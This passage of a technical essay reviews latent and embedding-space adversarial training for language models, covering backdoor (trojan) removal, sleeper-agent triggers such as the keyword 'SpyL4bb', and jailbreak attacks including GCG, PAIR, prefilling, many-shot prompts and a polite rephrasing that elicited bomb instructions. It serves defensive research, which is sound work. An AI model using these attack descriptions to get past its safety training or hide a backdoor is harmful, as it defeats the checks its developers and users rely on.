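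ARC answers that such a coincidence always has a structural reason, which somebody could find and give to the estimator as "advice". ARC does not yet know how to do this in general. The researcher writes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time defining catastrophic behaviour mathematically, so the specification problem that worried Shah remains.

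Unlike a convex bound, an estimate of this kind depends on which inputs the model will receive. ARC is willing to learn about those inputs from samples because it reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. Samples are not enough for RSA-2048, because no text written so far contains a factor. The estimator would need a prior assumption about when one will appear, much as Hubinger's overseer would.

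The trigger may also be impossible to recognise in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can extract more from its code than from running it. If a network were scrambled this way, neither an adversary looking for a description nor a mechanistic estimator could find the check for a factor. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record each structure as it forms, which a customer who receives only the finished weights cannot do.

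## Letting the adversary change internal activations

A model that checks its input for a factor of RSA-2048 must record the result of the check somewhere in its activations. An adversary that can alter the activations might switch on the bad behaviour without factoring the number or describing an input that contains a factor. Christiano suggested in 2018 that an adversary might control some of a model's internal computation, and *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) turned the suggestion into a training procedure.

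Jermyn calls the model the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. After the Agent has processed an input, the Surgeon looks for a change to the Agent's activations that makes it perform badly. Training then updates the Agent to perform well despite the change. The changes resemble intrusive thoughts. For example, the Surgeon can make the Agent represent the idea of hurting people while it reads a harmless prompt, and the Agent has to learn not to act on that idea. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search program rather than a second large network, because a capable Surgeon might have its own goal and train the Agent to share it.

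### The procedure

Ordinary adversarial training adds a perturbation δ to the input, while latent adversarial training (LAT) adds it to the latent state at a chosen layer. Let h stand for the layers up to that one, r for the remaining layers and L for the training loss. The two objectives are

ordinary: minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( r(h(x + δ)), y ) ],

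latent: minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( r(h(x) + δ), y ) ].

Here θ covers the weights of both h and r, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. A training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of examples up to the chosen layer and keep the latent states.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation of each state, no larger than ε, that raises the loss.
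3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed states.
4. Move on to the next batch and search again, because the old perturbations may no longer work on the new weights.

Running PGD on activations is especially convenient for language models because their prompts are made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed in small steps. Activations are continuous, so PGD can use gradients to adjust them in any direction.

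### How much freedom to give the adversary

An adversary that can change internal activations without limit always wins. Jermyn gives the example of a language model that must never write the word "kill". If the adversary can alter the final layer, it can push the activations towards that word whatever the model has learned. Jermyn therefore suggests keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. If the limits were too loose, training would make no progress, so a developer would easily notice.

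Limits that are too tight are harder to notice, because they make the model look robust. A reader of the essay pointed out that a model with an RSA-2048 trigger might store the result of its check in one neuron that jumps from a very small value to a very large one. An adversary restricted to small changes could not move that neuron far enough directly. It would have to make many small changes to the neurons that feed into that one, and finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the adversary could make a few large changes or many small ones.

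Suppose one model misbehaves when a single neuron's activation rises by 5, and another when the activations of 100 neurons each rise by 0.5. The norm, the formula for the size of a perturbation, determines which of these changes are small enough for the adversary to make.

| How the limit measures size | One neuron rises by 5 | 100 neurons rise by 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L∞ norm) | 5 | 0.5 |
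| Straight-line distance (L2 norm) | 5 | 5 |
| Sum of all changes (L1 norm) | 5 | 50 |

A cap of 1 on each neuron would expose only the second model's failure, while a total budget of 10 would expose only the first model's. An L2 limit of 5 would expose both. Jermyn liked the idea of a budget and also proposed calculating from the weights the largest value an activation could reach, then using that as a cap.

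Another reader asked why training would not just make the model's internals harder to attack, for instance by scrambling them. Jermyn agreed that LAT pushes in that direction, but hoped that real robustness would be easier to learn than scrambling. The essay also warns that LAT cannot repair a model that is already robustly deceptive, so developers would need to use it from the start of training. Later experiments did not test LAT from the start, because they all applied it to models that were already trained.

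### The first tests on unforeseen failures

In their 2024 experiments, Casper and colleagues wanted models to withstand unusual inputs that their developers had not anticipated. They used latent perturbations during training as a stand-in for those inputs, and were not defending against an attacker who can change activations directly. They hypothesized that failures on such inputs are easier to trigger from the latent state, where the network represents concepts more compactly.

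To test this, the researchers tampered with the training data to plant trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They then trained each model further on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial perturbations to the input, adversarial perturbations to a hidden layer, or random perturbations to the same hidden layer. The random perturbations were a control to show whether the adversary's search made a difference. None of this further training used the triggers.

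The image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Four of the network's eight trojans were triggered by a small patch, and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some photographs. After training the network for one pass through the clean data, the team measured its accuracy on ordinary test images, on images altered by 18 kinds of attack that the network had not been trained against, and on images with the triggers.

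Robust training often lowers ordinary accuracy, so the researchers varied ε, saved each model at several points in training, and plotted robustness against ordinary accuracy. The best available trade-offs form a curve. Latent training supplied every point on it, and its improvement in the area under the curve exceeded that of input-space training by the following amounts:

| What the test measured | How much larger the improvement was |
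|---|---|
| Robustness to the 18 held-out attacks | 68% |
| Removal of patch trojans | 68% |
| Removal of natural-feature trojans | 1.5% |

These percentages compare two improvements, so a large percentage need not mean a large gain in accuracy. If input-space training enlarged an area by 1 unit, a 68% larger improvement would be 1.68 units. The curve also keeps the models that did best on the held-out attacks, but a developer could not choose a model by testing it on attacks that nobody has foreseen.

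Even so, the result partly supports the hypothesis. Training on latent perturbations helped against other kinds of attacks, so the search must have reached some useful states. Input-space training did worse than expected, leaving most of the saved models more vulnerable to the held-out attacks than before training. But the 18 attacks are themselves searches, so each gives only a lower bound on how badly the network can fail.

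The team chose the layer by trying several. For ResNet-50, it chose the activations just after the convolutional blocks, where only a pooling step and a linear classifier remain, much closer to the output than Jermyn had advised. For the language models, it chose early layers, the third of 24 and the fourth of 32. It also tried measuring each neuron's change relative to its normal variation, which made no clear difference. The clipping to each batch's range was meant to keep the adversary away from irrelevant states.

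For text classification, Casper and colleagues used the injury-detection data that Ziegler and colleagues had collected. Each of the eight trojans was a mislabelled passage that appeared 250 times in the training data. The input-space method here perturbed the token embeddings, the vectors into which a language model first converts its tokens. Latent training's advantage was only 1.1% on adversarial passages written by people and 1.0% on trojans, again comparing improvements in area. It did best where the models balanced ordinary and robust performance, but it did not produce every point on the curve.

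The text-generation results were mixed. The team trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, including eight trojans in which a keyword triggered a nonsensical string. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples and measured how well it forgot the undesirable text and the trojans. They ran the experiment on two datasets, one from Anthropic and one called BeaverTails.

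On the Anthropic data, latent training removed trojans better than embedding-space training but had no clear advantage in making the model forget undesirable text. On BeaverTails, latent training was better at making the model forget but worse at removing trojans, even though the trojans were the same. Latent training, embedding-space training and random perturbations all made a trojan stronger with some settings and stopping times. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot directly detect this.

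Casper and colleagues found that LAT was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They knew of no principled way to choose ε. They also suggested that LAT might support stronger assurances of robustness because latent attacks relax input attacks, but their training procedure provides neither coverage nor an upper bound.

### Perturbing token embeddings

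Researchers working on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, had a more practical reason to leave the space of real inputs, which is that searching it takes a lot of computation. A widely used attack called GCG appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to comply. One attack can require running the model hundreds of thousands of times. R2D2, an earlier defence, ran a less compute-intensive version of GCG during training and still needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example.

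Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the token search with perturbations to the embeddings. If the prompt's tokens have embeddings E(v₁), …, E(vₙ), the adversary may submit

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

The team set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. Each attack took ten gradient steps, and the training run needed at least 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 did.

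The adversary chooses a perturbation to try to make one particular harmful reply more likely. Training then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under the same perturbation. A model could meet this objective by refusing everything, so the CAT method also trains on ordinary conversations. A variant called CAPO doesn't use these conversations, and instead penalises departures from the original model's behaviour.

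In tests on real text, PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against a comparable model trained with CAT. The small model Gemma gained no robustness when the researchers ran CAPO on it without the perturbations, so the improvement did not come just from extra training on refusals.

With CAPO, Phi-3-mini withstood every attack in the main evaluation. However, that evaluation used 40 harmful requests, and no successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, even for the same attacks on similar requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 suggests that they used about four models.

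Merely changing how a request was phrased caused failures. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when a user phrased the request as a command, but gave bomb-making instructions to a user who began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to style in their own models. A user could trigger this failure with a polite request and no optimisation, so high scores against GCG and PAIR were weak evidence that a model would avoid it.

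*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, published in 2026, seeks to explain theoretically why training on perturbed embeddings helps against attacks on the input. It studies a simplified model that learns a task from N examples in its prompt. Training perturbs the embeddings of all N examples, while the test attack changes the last M examples before the model embeds them. The inputs are vectors, and a linear map turns them into embeddings. Real prompts are made of discrete tokens, so the theory does not directly show which prompts a perturbed embedding corresponds to.

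### Targeting a known kind of failure

The adversary of Casper and colleagues was untargeted: it pushed the model away from the correct answer without preferring any particular mistake. A developer often knows roughly which behaviour to prevent. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used that knowledge by giving the adversary a harmful reply to aim for. For a prompt x, the adversary maximises

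log P(harmful reply | h(x) + δ) + log( 1 − P(refusal | h(x) + δ) ).

The trainer holds δ fixed and maximises the same expression with the two replies swapped. At the same time, it trains the model on ordinary conversations or penalises changes in the model's replies to them. The adversary may perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the two sides train on different replies. The team got better results from perturbing four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own L2 limit, than from perturbing one.

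In the jailbreak experiments, the researchers combined these latent attacks with embedding attacks. The rates below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as judged by an automated grader. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
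|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone made PAIR more successful. The adversarial training reversed this, but it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%. This table doesn't show how much of the effect came from the latent attacks and how much from the embedding attacks. On Llama 2, where Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone, adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness. Training with untargeted latent attacks worked about as well as training with targeted ones against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

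The grader sometimes counted harmless replies as successful attacks, so the true success rates for these attacks may be lower than those in the table. However, the researchers manually found jailbreaks that got past the trained Llama 3 model, including a request for dangerous instructions framed as interest in history.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of a hidden trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which another team had planted backdoors (also called trojans). A secret keyword made each model answer harmful requests helpfully. They tried to remove the backdoors without using the keywords, by training the models to prefer harmless replies, both with and without latent attacks. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The results varied, as two of the five cases show.

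| Keyword | Original, with keyword | Preference training, with keyword | Latent attacks added, with keyword | Latent attacks added, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

Latent attacks made a large difference in both cases, and the adversary never had to guess the keyword. But the keyword still had a considerable effect on the second model, lowering its score by almost 4 points. The test also covered only one keyword per model. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest a solution to "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only under a secret condition. However, they had to know roughly what the bad behaviour was. An adversary designed to elicit harmful replies may never activate a backdoor that does something else, such as inserting a security flaw into code.

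The targeted score is also lower than the true badness for some states, because it measures only the probability of one particular harmful reply. A perturbed model might be very unlikely to write that exact text but very likely to write another that is just as dangerous. So even the exact maximum of the score over all permitted perturbations would not bound the chance of harmful behaviour.

In a third experiment, the researchers tried to make models forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking. Latent attacks generally improved the forgetting, but brief retraining restored much of the knowledge. The researchers retrained each model on the same two examples for up to 20 steps. On average, this closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's test scores for models trained without LAT, and 59.9% for models trained with it. Much of the information had evidently survived in the weights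 or was easy to rebuild.

### Newer training methods

Two methods from 2026 address different weaknesses in this approach. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, May 2026) introduces WARDEN, which changes how training combines the losses from different prompts. Methods such as CAPO attack each prompt's embeddings and then average the losses, so a few prompts on which the attack works very well may have little influence. WARDEN instead minimises the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the training examples within a set limit.

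In the version the team tested, each example's weight is proportional to exp(L/t), where L is its loss and t controls how strongly training concentrates on hard cases. Suppose three prompts have a loss of 0 and a fourth has a loss of 4. The fourth gets 25% of the weight with ordinary averaging, 71% with t = 2, and about 26% with t = 100. WARDEN can recalculate t for every batch, which worked much better in the tests than keeping it fixed.

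On Mistral-7B, this version cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on a CAPO-trained model from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 38 of 40 harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, the success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the number of harmless requests the model answered fell from 39 to 19, so some of the Zephyr model's apparent robustness may come from refusing harmful and harmless requests alike.

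WARDEN covers the "worst case" only in a narrow sense. It can give more weight to difficult training prompts but none to prompts outside the training set, and it still relies on PGD to attack each training prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore say the method does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

In October, *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed the narrow range of attacks. An adversary that always aims for a fixed harmful reply tends to produce the same kind of failure, usually direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks may use role-play, other languages or computer code. The paper's adversary has no target reply. It learns 64 directions at once, adds each to the activations at layer 10, and measures how the activations at layer 20 change on average over a batch of harmful prompts.

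The adversary tries to make these changes large and different from one another. It makes them the columns of a matrix and maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2, so the adversary gains by finding a second kind of effect. Averaging over several prompts also favours directions that have a similar effect on all of them. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every direction while keeping its usual replies to harmless ones.

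In one run, the random starting directions produced harmful replies 17% of the time. After a few steps, the rate was around 70% and the replies were more varied. On Qwen2.5-7B, an attack that hides requests in code had an average harmfulness score of 23.3 against the original model, 19.9 after targeted LAT and 6.3 after the new training. On Llama 3, however, targeted LAT did slightly better against an attack that uses a few worked examples. The new training also raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Qwen refused from 5.6% to 12.5%, although targeted LAT raised it to 21.5%.

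To test whether variety or number mattered, Chen and colleagues trained one model against 512 directions and another against the 64 that differed most from each other. The two were about equally robust. This supports the idea that covering more kinds of failure helps, but the adversary's objective measures only how far the activations at layer 20 move. Small changes there may be more dangerous than large ones, so even a proven maximum of the nuclear norm would not limit how harmful the replies could be.

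Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding vectors to activations explores only straight lines around the states a model already reaches, while real jailbreaks probably produce more complicated changes. Allowing larger perturbations does not, alone, make up for this. On Qwen, a strength of 15 gave the best results. At higher strengths, the perturbed model's replies became less harmful on average, and the trained model became slightly easier to jailbreak and refused more harmless requests.

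## Checking that the enlarged set matches the real inputs

Coverage requires that Z, the set the adversary searches, contain h(X), the set of all latent states that real inputs produce. Extra states in Z can cause false alarms. The sets that researchers use to train language models usually leave out the states that many real prompts produce and consist almost entirely of states that no prompt produces.

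### What a ball around the training data leaves out

Most of the methods in the last section let the adversary move a limited distance ε from each training example. Together they search a union of balls,

Z = B(h(x₁), ε) ∪ … ∪ B(h(xₙ), ε),

where B(c, ε) contains every state within distance ε of c. Z covers a new input only if its latent state lies within ε of some training example's state.

The number of examples this takes grows quickly with the number of independent ways the real states can vary. In the two-neuron network with p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(2x − 1), the real states form a bent line about 1.6 long. A ball of radius 0.1 covers about 0.2 of that length, so nine evenly spaced examples are enough. If the real states of a larger layer varied in ten independent ways, each like that line, covering them would take roughly 9¹⁰ examples, or 3.5 billion.

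Token embeddings leave larger gaps, because real prompts are isolated points. The largest ε that Xhonneux and colleagues used was 10% of the average size of an embedding. Even at that ε, a perturbation can move one embedding of average size to another only if their directions differ by less than six degrees. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), which uses perturbations to help a model learn a series of tasks, maps each perturbed embedding back to the nearest real token. It finds that a perturbation can change the embeddings substantially without changing any of the tokens they map back to.

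A ball around a prompt's embeddings can therefore contain infinitely many vectors but only one real prompt, at its centre. A paraphrase or translation of that prompt lies outside the ball. Training inside the ball may still help with such prompts, as the jailbreak results showed, but we can't tell which ones from the ball's size.

Clipping activations to the current batch's range, as Casper and colleagues do, further limits the adversary to states that lie in both the ball and that range.

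Suppose each neuron is limited to the range of values it took on a batch of 99 inputs. A new input from the same source has a 2% chance of falling outside the range at any one neuron. With 100 independent neurons, the chance that it falls outside at least one range is 87%. A single range for the whole layer would exclude less. Separate ranges would also exclude one of the states the adversary most needs to reach, the state a hidden trigger produces, if the trigger drives a neuron far above its values on clean data.

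### Moving the balls to other prompts

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tried to cover more real prompts by moving the balls instead of enlarging them. They started from rephrasings of each harmful request, which a language model writes using 40 strategies of persuasion. With x as the embeddings of the original request and R(x) as the set of rephrasings, the methods they compared use these sets:

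- **Continuous training (CAT):** B(x, ε)
- **Paraphrase training:** R(x)
- **DualAT:** R(x) ∪ B(x, ε)
- **MixAT:** R(x) + B(0, ε) = { x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

If the original request is at 0 on a number line, two rephrasings are at 3 and 7, and ε is 1, then CAT covers the interval from −1 to 1. DualAT covers that interval plus the single points 3 and 7. MixAT covers the intervals from 2 to 4 and from 6 to 8. It also covers the interval around 0, because by default about half of its training batches use the original request as the centre. Of the three, only MixAT would cover a real prompt at 3.5.

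To measure robustness, the team made each of 40 harmful requests directly and with six kinds of attack, then counted the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. This share is at least as high as the success rate of any single attack, and it is higher when different attacks succeed on different requests. The results below are for Zephyr-7B. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model still answered.

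| Training | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| CAT (the team's rerun) | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, penalising changed replies | 85.0% | 45.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| LAT, with ordinary conversations | 27.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
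| Paraphrases only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

The LAT rows also come from the team's own training runs and may understate how well the method works. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded on 40% of requests against the LAT model that its developers released, compared with 67.5% against the team's rerun.

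DualAT and MixAT differ by only three requests out of 40 in this table. But across nine mixes of original and rephrased requests, MixAT had the lower share in eight. In one case the figures were 10% and 65%. Perturbing the rephrasings therefore seems to provide a benefit that training on the two sets side by side does not.

The quality of the search also matters. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance against the original model, instead of attacking the current model at each step, the share of broken requests rose to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

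Every attack is a search that can miss a working prompt, so the share of requests broken is a noisy lower bound on the share that some prompt would break. Repeating five of the attacks on the published CAT model with new random seeds gave 70%, 40% and 55%. MixAT's results varied less, from 12.5% to 17.5%. In a set of tests that left out GCG and needed less compute, no attack broke MixAT on the 40 requests, but the attacks broke 6.7% of a set of 240. On another model, Mistral-7B, they broke 52.5% even after MixAT training.

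To support the claim that its method covers more of the space, MixAT compared versions of a harmful request using a separate embedding model. Combining a paraphrase with a perturbation moved the request furthest from the original. This shows that the adversary reached a new part of the space, but not how many real prompts are nearby.

### An unlimited radius and a limited search

Removing the limit on ε fixes coverage more directly. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) did this with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They set the radius to 10⁷, which they treat as infinite, mainly to have one less setting to tune. The ball around a prompt then contains every token sequence of the same length.

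The ball includes harmless questions, so a model that refused everywhere in it would refuse every question of that length. Training does not push the model this far because the adversary takes only 20 gradient steps on Llama 3 and 40 on Qwen2.5. If each step moves an embedding by at most s, T steps move it at most T · s from its starting point. The search explores a much smaller region than the one in the formula, and even within that region it gives no upper bound.

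Hu and colleagues separate two sources of error in adversarial training. Data-coverage error arises when the training prompts miss part of what users might write, such as a harmful request rephrased in the past tense. Optimisation error arises when the search around a training prompt misses the worst perturbation. They think earlier methods dealt with optimisation error and neglected data coverage.

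To reduce the coverage error, they generated new prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion model can fill in either part of a conversation, so it can also generate prompts that fit a given harmful reply. They kept the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts for each kind of harmful behaviour, then ran continuous adversarial training on them. The table gives success rates against Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. "Random edits" are up to 1,000 versions of a prompt with scrambled words, changed capitals and similar noise.

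| Training | GCG | Random edits | Diffusion-written prompts | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT, unlimited radius | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with added GCG prompts | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT and DAT had the same radius and the same number of search steps here, and both balls contained every prompt of the right length. Yet attacks succeeded on 88% of requests with CAT and 36% with DAT. The main difference was where the searches started, so the nominal size of the set is a poor guide to what a model has learned to withstand.

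The two middle approaches also support the division into two errors. CAT withstood random edits but failed on diffusion-written prompts, while training on those prompts without perturbations had the opposite result. Each approach left 88% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack.

DAT's advantage is narrower than the last column suggests. It comes almost entirely from the diffusion-written prompts, and a diffusion model also wrote DAT's training prompts. DAT did slightly worse than CAT against GCG. In defence of the test, the team found that diffusion-written prompts transfer between models much better than GCG's do, which suggests that they expose common weaknesses rather than the quirks of one network. Increasing the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also reduced the success rate of diffusion-written attacks from 54% to 22%.

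Hu and colleagues add a theorem about coverage. Let the worst loss around any prompt lie between −M and M. Let η be the average total variation distance between the real prompts for a harmful reply and the ones the diffusion model writes. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of prompts. Then

| average worst loss on real prompts − average worst loss on generated prompts | ≤ 2Mη.

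With η = 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 0.1M. With η = 1, the theorem adds no information, because any two numbers between −M and M differ by at most 2M. Nobody has measured η for real prompts. The theorem also concerns an average, which a rare prompt with a terrible result may barely affect. It refers to the true worst loss around each prompt, which 20 gradient steps can only underestimate. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 proposals also changes the distribution, so η would have to describe the selected prompts.

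### A robustness bound from a simplified model

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, by Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang, proves that training on perturbed embeddings limits the damage from attacks on inputs, but for a much simpler system than a chatbot. The model has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity, and it learns a linear regression task from the N examples in its prompt. The inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, and a matrix W turns them into embeddings.

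Let ε be the limit on each embedding perturbation in training, and ρ the limit on each of the M inputs that an attacker changes at test time. Fu and Wang prove that the average squared error under the worst attack is at most

C · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′,

where σ₁, …, σ_d are the singular values of the trained W, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. C and C′ are constants that the theorem does not specify.

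If every singular value stays at 1, raising ε from 1 to 2 increases the denominator from 2 to 17, which makes the fraction 8.5 times smaller. This supports the idea that a larger embedding radius protects against attacks on the input. But C′ does not shrink, so the formula does not show that the error approaches zero. Training with a different ε may also change the singular values.

The proof makes several other assumptions:

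- Training minimises a formula that is at least as large as the worst loss under any permitted perturbation. Real training uses PGD, which returns a value that may be too small.
- The weights start from a particular pattern, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps.
- The embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs.

The last condition suits a language model if we represent each token as a one-hot vector, since vocabularies are usually much larger than embeddings. But one-hot vectors do not follow a bell-shaped distribution.

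Coverage is easy to check in this simplified model. Moving an input by ρ moves its embedding by at most σ_max · ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value, so a radius of at least σ_max · ρ covers every permitted attack. With real text, swapping one token for another moves the embedding by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. To cover every swap, the radius would have to be at least the largest such distance in the vocabulary, which is normally far more than 10% of an average embedding's length.

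Fu and Wang also trained six language models and tested another consequence of the theorem, that W should have no very large or very small singular values. Penalising the spread of these values cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 23.6% to 15.6%, with almost no change in the quality of ordinary replies. On Llama 3.1, the penalty made ordinary replies considerably worse and did not clearly improve robustness. All six models were trained with ε = 0.05, so the experiments did not test the prediction about larger radii.

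### States and prompts that cannot occur

Enlarging the set to cover more real cases usually adds unreal ones. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Under mild assumptions, steering almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce, because a model accepts a finite number of prompts and their states are isolated points in a continuous space. Even if someone chooses the vector to match a real state at one token, the states at the next token almost surely differ. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and ordinary training from random weights, so it does not cover a network that a supplier has built by hand.

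Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful attack on activations does not show that any prompt could do the same. But the theorem covers only exact matches, so it does not establish how far away the nearest reachable state is or whether the model also misbehaves there. Nearly every perturbed state is unreachable, so a tester who dismissed all failures at unreachable states would dismiss almost everything a latent adversary finds. Some of those failures correspond to failures on real inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues weakened genuine backdoors by training against latent perturbations, without knowing the keywords.

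Some points in the enlarged set have no counterpart in text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that attacks on embeddings often stop working when researchers convert the embeddings to real tokens.

A developer can avoid unreal states by training on text, although strong attacks are harder to find that way. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *SecPO* to protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. They trained on text attacks they had strengthened by search. This made three strong attacks 1.5 to 14.5 times less successful than against an earlier defence trained on weaker, fixed attacks.

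If the set is so large that every model fails, as Christiano warned could happen, the test cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. During training, an adversary that is too powerful can make the model lose useful behaviour in order to withstand states that will never arise.

Robust training has often reduced models' ordinary performance. Fu and Wang had a judge compare each model's replies with those of an older reference model. Mistral-7B won 91% of the comparisons before continuous training and 16% afterwards, while Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 91% to 77%. In Dékány and colleagues' experiments, the LAT version of Zephyr with the lower attack rate scored 22.9% on a four-option general knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%. Some of its apparent robustness may be an inability to answer any question competently.

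Unreal states are one possible cause of the loss, and the refusal training in these methods is another. Training on paraphrases alone partly separates the two. It taught Zephyr the same refusals without perturbations, and the model still answered 94% of the harmless requests, compared with 47% for DualAT. But one MixAT run that perturbed only the paraphrases also answered 94%, and attacks succeeded on only 12.5% of the harmful requests, so perturbing embeddings doesn't inevitably cause the loss. That single run is weak evidence, though, because the share of harmless requests answered ranged from 63% to 88% across three training runs of the default version.

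### A checking procedure

1. **Write the set as a formula.** Include the layer, the token positions, the prompt length, the norm, the radius and any clipping. If the search can't reach the edge of the set, also record how far it actually moves.
2. **Look for a proof of coverage.** Calculated activation ranges can provide one, and so can a radius larger than the greatest distance between two token embeddings, for prompts of a fixed length. Ranges taken from a batch cannot.
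3. **If there is no proof, test the set on real inputs that played no part in building it.** Include paraphrases, translations and known jailbreaks, and compute how many of their latent states fall inside. A single permitted input outside disproves coverage. If none of n random inputs falls outside, the true share outside is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), so 300 inputs support a limit of about 1%. This holds only for inputs from the same source.
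4. **Try to reproduce each latent failure with a real input.** Run the unmodified network on every candidate, and report confirmed and unconfirmed failures separately. Failing to find an input does not prove that the failure is a false alarm.
5. **Check that the adversary is not too strong.** Run it on a model that should pass, and see whether training against it makes the model refuse harmless requests or lose general ability. If so, add constraints that every real state satisfies. Reducing the radius would also weaken the adversary, but it could remove real states from the set.

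## Combining an enlarged domain with a proven bound

Latent adversarial training enlarges the adversary's domain and then searches it, which proves nothing about the states the search misses. A developer can instead compute a proven bound over a similarly enlarged domain. Two defences for text classifiers are easy to compare because their domains are similar and only one computes a bound.

### Two defences against word substitution

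Both defences deal with an attacker who may replace any word in a text with a similar one, such as "films" with "movies". The classifier should give the same answer whichever words the attacker picks. With up to eight substitutes per word, a typical review in the IMDB film dataset has about 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to test.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues studied classifiers that turn each word into a vector. They drew the smallest box around the vectors of each word's permitted choices and propagated interval bounds from these boxes to the output. Training minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the resulting upper bound. The network also learned to transform the word vectors so that each group of substitutes filled its box better. Without that step, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development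 reviews.

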